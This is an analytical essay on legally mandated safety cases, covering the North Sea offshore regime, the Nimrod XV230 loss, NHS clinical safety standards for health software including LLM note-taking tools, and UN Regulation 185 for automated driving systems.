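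Nine of the 21 companies said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Cullen had recommended the Regulations, so the two influences are hard to separate, and it is unclear from the answers how much the companies would have done without a legal duty. The companies had also made many engineering changes straight after the disaster, some of them under a prescriptive 1989 rule that required emergency valves on pipelines.

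The most impressive number is an estimated fall of about 70% in average individual risk, which Oil & Gas Journal attributes to the same evaluation. The estimate came from a sample of operators' own risk calculations, and an operator that wanted its safety case accepted had a reason to calculate a large fall. Some of the managers whom the Aberdeen researchers interviewed doubted such estimates, and companies often hired contractors to make them.

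Injury figures give little evidence of whether the regime made disasters less likely. Wilkinson cites an HSE series that starts only in the late 1990s, after the regime began, and warns that everyday injuries do not track the risk of a disaster. A platform can have fewer minor injuries while its gas valves corrode. Counts of gas and oil leaks would be a better measure, because a leak can start a fire. But HSE began collecting them systematically only in late 1992, so no comparable record exists from before the Regulations.

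Zotov argues that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea have ceased. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. If a disaster like Piper Alpha happened at random once every 25 years on average, there would be a 37% chance that a given 25 years would pass without one, even with no safety improvements. It would take about 75 years without a disaster to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

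Later official work is also favourable, though none of it isolates the effect of the safety cases. A 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that the Regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Vectra found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the 2005 Regulations. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* describes an attempt to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of the old certificates, but the researchers had to imagine how certification would have continued.

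An accepted safety case also does not ensure that equipment is maintained. After a later inspection programme, HSE reported that offshore companies were willing to tolerate more deterioration in their barriers against major accidents rather than repair them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three York researchers who work on safety cases themselves, conclude in *Safety Cases* (2020) that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor across all industries. They think the useful question is whether a safety case improves safety more than spending the same money another way, such as on strict standards for each field. An experiment to test this would require two teams to assure the same system by different methods, which few companies would pay for. They suggest starting with studies of how engineers write and use safety cases.

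The offshore evidence suggests that the duty probably led companies to find hazards they had overlooked. It does not show how many lives this saved, or whether stricter rules under the same regulator would have saved fewer.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument against relying on safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that few rigorous studies had tested them. She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson accepts that few rigorous studies had been done, but replies that she gave no source for her claim about accident rates and that published North Sea data do not support it.

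Wilkinson is also unpersuaded by her comparison with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which follow prescriptive rules. One organisation runs a few classes of submarine, so a single set of rules can fit them all. Many companies operate offshore, with installations ranging from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design. If Wilkinson is right, the case for prescription is stronger where the regulated systems are few and similar.

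Leveson's more troubling objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of this bias. Habli and colleagues consider this criticism credible.

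One remedy for confirmation bias is to have someone write a countercase, an argument that the top-level claim is false. For the platform, that would mean trying to show how gas could reach the living quarters despite the detectors. Wilkinson relies on the regulator for this challenge, and thinks Leveson paid too little attention to that role. He spent ten years at HSE's offshore division and helped design Australia's offshore regulator, so he is not neutral, but his point is a good one because confirmation bias matters less if a competent person with no stake in the answer can reject the case.

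*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises another of Leveson's objections, that developers write safety cases after finishing the design. Habli and colleagues reject the claim that this always happens. It did happen on a large scale offshore, because those first 225 cases were for existing installations. Operators could still add a wall or a valve, but they could hardly move the living quarters.

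### The refinery dispute

American officials argued over a similar mandate after a corroded pipe burst and caused a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. Thousands of people sought medical treatment. Staff at the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue rules, proposed in a draft report that California require safety cases from its refineries. In January 2014 a majority of the three-member board declined to adopt the report.

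Refineries already had to analyse their hazards. The staff wanted to add a duty to reduce risk as far as practicable and a requirement to satisfy a regulator before a refinery could run. Sceptics questioned the evidence and whether a state agency could hire enough people able to judge safety cases. California tightened its refinery rules in 2017 but did not require refineries to have an accepted safety case to operate.

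Wilkinson, who favours safety cases, lends some support to the sceptics' worry about staff. He thought that British and Australian offshore regulators had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past. He regards a regulator of that kind as the answer to confirmation bias, and legislators who copied the British duty without paying for one would leave that out.

### How the Nimrod's safety case passed

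On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, overflowing fuel ran back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire-extinguishing system.

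According to the Military Aviation Authority, which has regulated British military flying since the inquiry into the loss, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The valve that let out the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. Engineers could have found this hazard by thinking about how the parts affected one another, which a safety case should make them do, but inspectors looking for broken parts would not have found it.

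The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, had written the first two parts of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence had written the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. In his summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

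BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and labelled H73 "Tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

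The Military Aviation Authority lists several factual errors in the case:

| What the safety case claimed | What the aircraft was like |
|---|---|
| A system detected and put out fires in the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
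| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

Taken literally, the last claim would mean that the fleet flew 30 million hours in 1988, which would require about 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop all year.

People at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected most of this. None of the aircrew or engineers there helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

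Haddon-Cave attributes all this carelessness to everyone involved believing that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case seemed like recording something they already knew. Those 30 years were poor evidence about the aircraft of 2004, because engineers had fitted its permanent mid-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the RAF had flown it much harder since the late 1990s. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told the offshore industry that people also assumed that a complex safety system must be a good one, and that they could relax once they had handed the safety case to the manufacturer.

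### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case was an extreme example of a wider problem. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described military safety cases of the time as fat, glossy documents written by consultants, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process that produced a case rather than whether its contents were true.

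Cullen had heard much the same about the railways in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The problem also occurs outside engineering. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod case with the food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of disease. Inspectors failed to notice that the plan contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled.

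Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and recommended keeping them. He wanted the military itself to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and focused on the worst risks. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He argued, following a suggestion from researchers at York, that the top-level claim should be that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe".

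Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the regulator own each aircraft's Risk Case is questionable, because a regulator that owns a case is badly placed to reject it. Offshore, the operator owns the case and HSE judges it. The Military Aviation Authority now follows that division more closely by requiring the people accountable for the risk to life to make the case.

The new name did not last. The authority's manual uses the term "Air System Safety Case" and still defines it as an argument that the aircraft is safe. It also reports that such cases too often just collect evidence without connecting it to that claim.

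### Which rule would have caught it

The Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and a sign-off meeting, so a law that required only those would have changed nothing. A different top-level claim might have helped a little, because an author who has to argue that the risk of fire is under control must at least say what controls it. But the Nimrod's safety case already named a control, which was a fire suppression system that did not exist.

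A ban on signing off a case with open or unclassified hazards would have stopped the handover in 2004. It would also be easy to enforce, since a clerk could do it without knowing anything about aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's current guidance takes a similar approach, and its *Hazard Log* says it is best practice to record each hazard as "open" at first. However, the ban would only have delayed the mistake over H73, because the project team later closed that hazard by mislabelling it.

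More signatures would not have helped much either. Under a UK government procedure of November 2007, people can sign a safety case report to agree to it or to endorse it, and neither signature requires anyone to look at an aircraft. Someone who agrees to a report confirms that it fairly represents the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so a person who knows very little could sign honestly. Someone who endorses a report asserts that it meets policy, procedures and good practice.

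The offshore rule on verification comes closest to what was missing for the Nimrod. A fire suppression system exists to limit a major accident, so a verifier on a platform would have to examine it. A verifier who looked for the Nimrod's would have found that it was not there. A similar rule for military aircraft could require a competent person who did not write the safety case to inspect, on an aircraft in service, every safeguard the case relies on and record what they found. QinetiQ was also supposed to be independent, so the duty to inspect and record matters as much as independence.

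The inspector would also need the power to ground the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence was both the customer for the Nimrod's safety case and the user of the aircraft, and it was short of money and busy in Afghanistan. It therefore had little reason to welcome bad news, whereas HSE does not depend on the oil from the platforms it regulates.

The case did not mention that fuel could run along the fuselage into the bay, so inspecting the listed safeguards would not have revealed that route. Service records showed that the valve could release fuel during refuelling, and that fuel on the outside of the fuselage could get back in through joints and seals further aft. A second rule should therefore require whoever writes the case to compare it with incident records before sign-off, and to reopen the relevant hazards after every serious incident. Such a rule would have required the project team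 to go back to H73 when the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in November 2004, almost two years before XV230 caught fire.

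## Clinical safety cases for health software in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety cases for its software, including products that use AI. The software can be used without a regulator accepting its safety case, whereas an offshore platform in British waters may not operate until HSE has accepted one. Most of the software in NHS hospitals appears not to have a safety case.

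### From statute to standard

Section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gives legal force to published information standards, two of which cover software safety. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use it. The legal duty is to follow the standards themselves, which are not an optional route to a presumption of conformity.

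Both standards require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report, and a clinical safety officer to approve the work. The hazard log lists the ways the software could harm a patient, with the risk and the controls for each. The report sets out the argument, based on that log, that the software is acceptably safe. The officer must be a clinician with training in digital safety. As Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), a maker needs only one safety case per product, but every organisation that deploys the product must write its own, because the risks depend on where and how staff use it.

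Each standard consists of a binding specification and guidance on how to follow it. According to NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards*, users can decide how to meet the requirements. *ALARP in Digital Health* (2018), by the consultancy Safehand, points out that even the familiar test of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" appears only in the guidance.

The same NHS England page overstates the duty by calling compliance mandatory. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. In English law, a body with that duty must take a standard seriously but may depart from it for a good reason. Because the duty falls on health and care bodies, DCB0129 has mostly reached software makers through their customers, who are not supposed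 to buy a product without its safety case.

### One hazard in a consultation-notes tool

Many clinicians now use tools that record a consultation and draft the notes with a large language model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations that adopt one to appoint a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 report and complete their own DCB0160 documents. The hazards it lists include missing information and errors of context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

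Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the tool leaves it out of the note. Months later, another doctor reads the record and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction that could be fatal. The safety officer enters this in the hazard log and rates it for likelihood and severity. The matrix below comes from a safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
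|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The death of one patient counts as major, and the death of several as catastrophic. Risk levels 4 and 5 are unacceptable. Level 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. Level 2 is acceptable only if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. Level 1 needs no action.

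To rate the likelihood, the officer needs to know how often the tool leaves things out. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports that language models writing clinical notes had an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.47%. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites other studies with hallucination rates of up to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

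The main control in NHS England's guidance is that a clinician reviews and approves each note before anyone acts on it. The table shows what this might achieve in one GP practice and across 1,000 practices using the same tool. All the figures are invented, but the tool's omission rate is close to the published one.

| Per year | One practice | 1,000 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who mention an allergy missing from their record | 100 | 100,000 |
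| Notes that leave it out (3 in 100) | 3 | 3,000 |
| Omissions the clinician overlooks (1 in 10) | 0.3 | 300 |
| Life-threatening reactions that follow (1 in 100) | 0.003 | 3 |

Without the review, the practice could expect 0.03 such reactions a year, or one every 33 years. Its safety officer might call that a low likelihood, which gives a risk level of 3. With the review, the practice could expect one every 333 years. That is surely "nearly negligible", the matrix's wording for a very low likelihood, so the residual risk is level 2. The practice can then claim in its safety case that the tool is acceptably safe there, provided a clinician checks every note.

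The maker has to rate the same hazard for its own safety case. If it counts all 1,000 practices, it should expect three life-threatening reactions a year even with the review. The likelihood is then very high and the risk is level 5, which requires further controls under the matrix. If the maker counts per practice or per consultation instead, the risk is level 2. The matrix defines likelihood only in words such as "possible", with no time period or number of patients, so the risk level can depend on what the maker chooses to count.

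The starting point for scoring risk is also ambiguous. The hazard log template from NHS England has columns for the initial risk and for existing controls. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 6* (2025) reports that organisations fill them in very differently, and that the standard does not define "existing controls". If clinicians already read their notes before signing them, one officer will count this as an existing control and start at level 2, while another will start at level 3 and record the reading as a control that lowers the risk. TORTUS, which makes a notes tool, avoids the problem in its own testing by scoring each error as if no clinician had looked at the note.

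That is a sensible precaution, because the clinician's review is the weakest part of the argument. NHS England lists overreliance on the tool as a risk. An omission is also harder to spot than an invented symptom, since nothing on the page is wrong. If tired clinicians caught only half the omissions rather than nine in ten, there would be five times as many reactions. A post published by the charity Patient Safety Learning describes training users about these errors as essential for now, but warns against clinicians checking only the parts of a note they consider risky. It also raises the question of whether software should have to meet a higher standard than people, who leave things out of notes too. A practice could answer that by comparing the tool's omissions with those in its older notes.

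A notes tool can also develop hazards that were not in the log when the officer approved it. Users can often type instructions, and NHS England warns that they may unintentionally make the tool do things outside its intended purpose, such as suggest a diagnosis. Under the guidance, a tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that summarises with generative AI probably is, and must be registered with the medicines and devices regulator. The two clinical safety standards apply to both kinds of tool.

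### How many NHS systems have a safety case

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the bodies that plan local services) in early 2025. They asked how many digital systems each organisation used, and how many had a safety case from the maker, the organisation itself, or both. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of these said how many systems they used. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

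| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Maker's and organisation's | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question, and each share is based on between 8,500 and 9,300 deployments. In the median organisation, about a quarter of systems had both safety cases. Thirteen organisations said all their systems did, and sixteen said none did.

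These figures probably make the gap look more dangerous than it is. The request, which James Paget University Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Request* reproduces, used the standards' definition of health IT and covered clerical software. A missing safety case for a purchasing system is unlikely to hurt anyone. NHS guidance has since limited the standards to products that affect a patient's care in more or less real time, although the specification contains no such limit. Some trusts counted three systems and one counted 1,115, so they clearly read the definition differently. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust, which had both safety cases for 11 of about 135 systems, warned that its count might not match other trusts'.

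However, the researchers counted documents without judging their quality. They know of safety cases that were barely altered templates or copies from another organisation, the same kind of paperwork that failed on the Nimrod. Some systems counted as fully assured may therefore be no safer as a result.

Nobody has measured how much harm the missing safety cases cause. Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025) cites a BBC investigation that found 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts, including three deaths. These findings do not show that a safety case would have prevented the harm. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues object that faults can stay hidden. An error in one version of QRISK2, a heart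 disease risk calculator, went unnoticed for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people.

### What happens to those who do not comply

Usually nothing happens when a manufacturer or healthcare provider fails to comply with the digital safety standards. In May 2026 HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, published a report on software for prescribing and giving medicines in hospitals. It found no national oversight or enforcement of the standards for either group. HSSIB recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, include compliance with DCB0160 for this software in its assessments.

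Suppliers are most likely to face some pressure when they sell. On one NHS purchasing route, NHS England recognises a supplier as compliant only once the supplier has a clinical safety officer. Makers of note-taking tools can join a national registry. However, NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that suppliers certify themselves and that NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. The page also says that NHS organisations have been instructed to deploy these tools "at pace". In May 2026, it still listed example hazard logs and safety cases as support to come.

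A hospital without a safety case also takes a legal risk. Oskrochi and colleagues expect that an injured patient's lawyers could use its absence as evidence of recklessness. That risk could deter a hospital's board from going without one, but only if the board knows about the duty. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, write that a letter from NHS England about notes tools revealed that many clinicians did not know about it. Both work commercially in the field and have an interest in stricter rules, but trusts' own replies support them. One trust said it did not ask suppliers for the DCB0129 documents because suppliers "should provide this by default".

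Staffing is the other obstacle. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a follow-up study, which found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study reported 107 systems, or about 80 per full-time officer. A full-time officer who reviewed every system once a year would have less than three working days for each, and many officers do this work alongside other duties. Their training typically takes 9 to 12 hours.

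### The review of the two standards

NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). All eleven focus groups held in 2025 wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and they consistently called the existing compliance mechanisms insufficient. They also named AI governance as a gap, and many participants favoured stricter requirements for riskier products. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address machine learning. A public consultation ran until 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The news site HTN reports that the consultation asked whether to replace the standards altogether, whether they should apply to medical devices, and whether to add cybersecurity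 requirements.

Parliament has strengthened the law behind the standards. Since July 2025, an amendment to the 2012 Act has allowed standards that bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 another has allowed such a duty to fall directly on IT suppliers. Neither amendment contains provisions specific to machine learning. NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions, but it expects future revisions to use the new powers.

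### Wording or enforcement

The 2018 standards constrain an AI developer more than a duty only to write a safety case would. The maker of a notes tool has to list hazards, rate them, and find a clinician willing to approve the result. But it can choose its own tests and decide what to count when it rates likelihood. NHS England's guidance is more specific about what can go wrong, but it leaves buyers to define their own measures of accuracy. Two developers could both comply even if one's tool omits 3% of allergies and the other's omits 10%.

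However, vague wording cannot explain most of the missing safety cases. An organisation that finds the acceptance criterion unclear would still produce a safety case, though a poor one. Five trusts, the largest with 50 systems, reported both safety cases for every system, so compliance is feasible at that size. The main causes are probably that nobody checks and that too few people have time for the work. The wording does contribute through the definition of health IT. Oskrochi and colleagues consider that definition clear, which is hard to reconcile with system counts that range from three to 1,115.

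Enforcement alone would probably lead trusts and makers to write many of the missing documents in a hurry. If inspectors started asking for safety cases next year, a trust with 80 systems per officer would have a strong reason to copy a template, and inspectors would have little ground to object under the current text. NHS England could make copying harder by requiring makers to rate likelihood across all the patients their product serves. It could also require evidence that a human check works. For a notes tool, a maker could remove known facts from a sample of draft notes in a trial and count how many of the gaps clinicians notice.

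## The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The United Nations has created the fullest legal duty to write a safety case for an AI product. In June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues vehicle rules. A parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) contains largely the same requirements. Under Regulation 185, a carmaker will have to convince a public authority that a car is safe before selling it, whereas an NHS hospital can use software that has no safety case.

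The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers that have an automated driving system, which does all the steering, braking and watching of the road, at least under certain conditions. "Driverless" is a loose term, since the rules also apply to a car whose driver may look away on a motorway but must take over on request.

### Two agreements, one set of requirements

The two texts have different legal force because they belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, says Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea, which approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and serves as a template for national rules. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from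 the US road safety agency NHTSA, WP.29 expects each party to start writing some or all of a GTR into national law. A party that cannot do so tells WP.29 why. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that governments may also set stricter rules.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

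The EU already had a rule of this kind, Regulation 2022/1426, but it covered only fully automated vehicles (recital 1, EUR-Lex). Another recital requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its life. This documentation was meant to supplement performance requirements and tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explained the rule for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

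Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the UN texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What the manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require a company that wants to sell driverless vehicles to describe in detail the conditions they will run in, including the roads, the weather, the light and the other traffic. The rules call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. For example, a company might want to sell driverless taxis that run in one city, day and night, at up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow.

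The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which covers how the whole organisation handles risk from development to the end of a vehicle's life. The safety case is a separate document that describes the driving system, sets out the safety concept (how the design and the tests are meant to keep people safe), and connects claims to evidence through arguments.

Most of the content of the first claims comes from the rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the top-level claim, while Sidley and Consumer Reports (2026) describe the driving requirements in the draft GTR. Arranged as a tree, the taxi's case would look roughly like this:

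- Top-level claim: the taxi poses no unreasonable safety risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
  - Sub-claim on collisions: its driving does not cause any, and if one is unavoidable, the taxi aims to make it less severe.
  - Sub-claim on perception: it detects and responds to whatever matters for driving.
  - Sub-claim on traffic law: it obeys the rules of the road in the city.
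  - Sub-claim on failures: if a part breaks or the taxi reaches the limits of its ODD, it reaches a safe state, for instance by pulling over.
  - Sub-claim on users: people can interact with it safely.
  - Sub-claim on testing: the tests reasonably cover the ODD and its boundaries, in normal driving, in near-crashes and during breakdowns.
    - *The Regulation stops here. Everything below is the manufacturer's choice.*
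    - Metric: the share of 120 combinations of road, weather, light and road user that the tests include.
    - Target: 90%.
    - Evidence: results from simulation, a test track and public roads.

The Regulation's requirements under the other sub-claims are about as general. It requires the taxi to detect a cyclist but does not specify from how far away, how reliably, or whether with cameras or radar.

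Adler and Klaes wanted legislators to write the first reasoning steps into law, and the UN rules come close to doing this, though some of the sub-claims may not fit. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, objects that the draft GTR confuses arguing that the system is safe with arguing that it complies with particular rules. For example, a taxi that crosses a solid white line to get round a broken-down lorry may be driving safely even though it breaks a traffic rule.

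The association also considers it unachievable to forbid a system from causing collisions, because sensors get blocked and braking takes time. Whether it is achievable depends on what counts as causing a collision. If someone runs into the road too late for any driver to stop, most people would not say that the taxi caused the collision. But if the taxi hits someone because mud is covering a camera, it probably did. The association would prefer a test of unreasonable risk here too, which would leave the manufacturer to argue about how much risk from blocked sensors is reasonable.

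The sub-claim on perception is harder to support for newer, end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for everything from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Such a system may have no separate detector to test, so engineers have to infer from the taxi's movements whether it noticed the cyclist. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group look at whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). Japan was concerned, among other things, about how to reproduce a system's behaviour and find the root cause of an accident.

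### How careful a careful driver is

The top-level claim contains two tests, unreasonable risk and comparison with a competent and careful driver, and neither has a number attached. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, says nobody can yet measure whether a system matches such a driver, and wants to rely on unreasonable risk until someone can. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supports the comparison as a general idea but says it is insufficient without objective criteria. Carmakers and consumer groups seldom share a complaint, but both seem right that the comparison lacks an objective measure.

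The official guidance is an attempt to explain the comparison without settling it. In May 2026 the British government proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and named two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under a further proposal in the same document, manufacturers could combine approaches, and authorities would presume none to be better than another.

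The choice of reference driver can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the taxi is passing a row of parked vans at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. One possible reference human driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². This driver covers 13.9 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. A taxi that hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h has done slightly better than this driver.

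A comparison of behaviour could start earlier, with the way careful people drive past parked vans. If they slow to 30 km/h, they can react and stop within about 13 metres, almost 7 metres short of the pedestrian. The same taxi would fail this comparison because it was already going too fast before the pedestrian came into view.

The Regulation could close this loophole without setting a number, by requiring the comparison to begin before the danger becomes visible.

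### Why driving alone cannot prove the claim

The company might prefer to skip most of the argument and let its taxis drive until their record is good enough. If the authority accepted a rate below 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles as proof of the top-level claim, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the limit. This is because, if the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a fatal crash would be e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5% at *n* = ln 20, or about 3.

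A thousand taxis that each cover 150 miles a day would take five and a half years. A single fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, even if it was bad luck. And bad luck is likely, because a good system can easily have a fatal crash in 300 million miles:

| True rate of fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Chance of driving 300 million miles without one |
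|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% |

A taxi twice as safe as the limit would fail almost four times out of five. The company would also have to keep the software unchanged for all those years, because miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so a limit on injuries is quicker to test. If the limit were 1 per million miles, 3 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicles met it. But in the offshore industry, minor injuries were a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, and the same may be true of driverless taxis that park well but handle motorway junctions badly.

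Staged encounters produce evidence faster. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 100,000 miles, and every collision is fatal. If the taxi hits fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians, this hazard causes fewer than 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles. If the company stages 3,000 encounters without a hit, which might take weeks, it can show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below 1 in 1,000.

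However, this leaves none of the limit for other hazards. If 50 equally common hazards share the limit, each needs 150,000 encounters, or 7.5 million altogether. The company can't stage that many on any test track, so it has to simulate most of them.

The safety case now depends on whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and on coverage, meaning whether the company thought of all the hazards. The draft GTR sets very detailed requirements for credible simulation. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, these extend to the qualifications of individual staff.

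### When a safety case counts as robust

Coverage means how much of what the taxi will meet on the road its tests include. The safety concept must describe how the manufacturer chose scenarios to cover the situations that it can reasonably foresee, as paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the Regulation puts it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several more provisions:

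- Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), the case must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".
- Under paragraph 8.3.1.4(g), a case is robust only if the test evidence "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events" where the vehicle will operate. That includes conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.
- Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the claims.
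- Under paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.5, they check whether the set of tests is suitable, in particular its coverage, consistency and relevance.

Road testing is one of the three kinds of test that assessors look at under the Regulation, although a manufacturer cannot rely on the number of miles driven. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it writes that under the Regulation "miles driven is not evidence".

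These criteria are stricter than a duty just to have a safety case. If the taxi's ODD includes heavy rain and the company never tested in it, an assessor has written grounds to reject the case. But the criteria still leave a lot of discretion, because "reasonable" is open to interpretation and the manufacturer can choose the metric.

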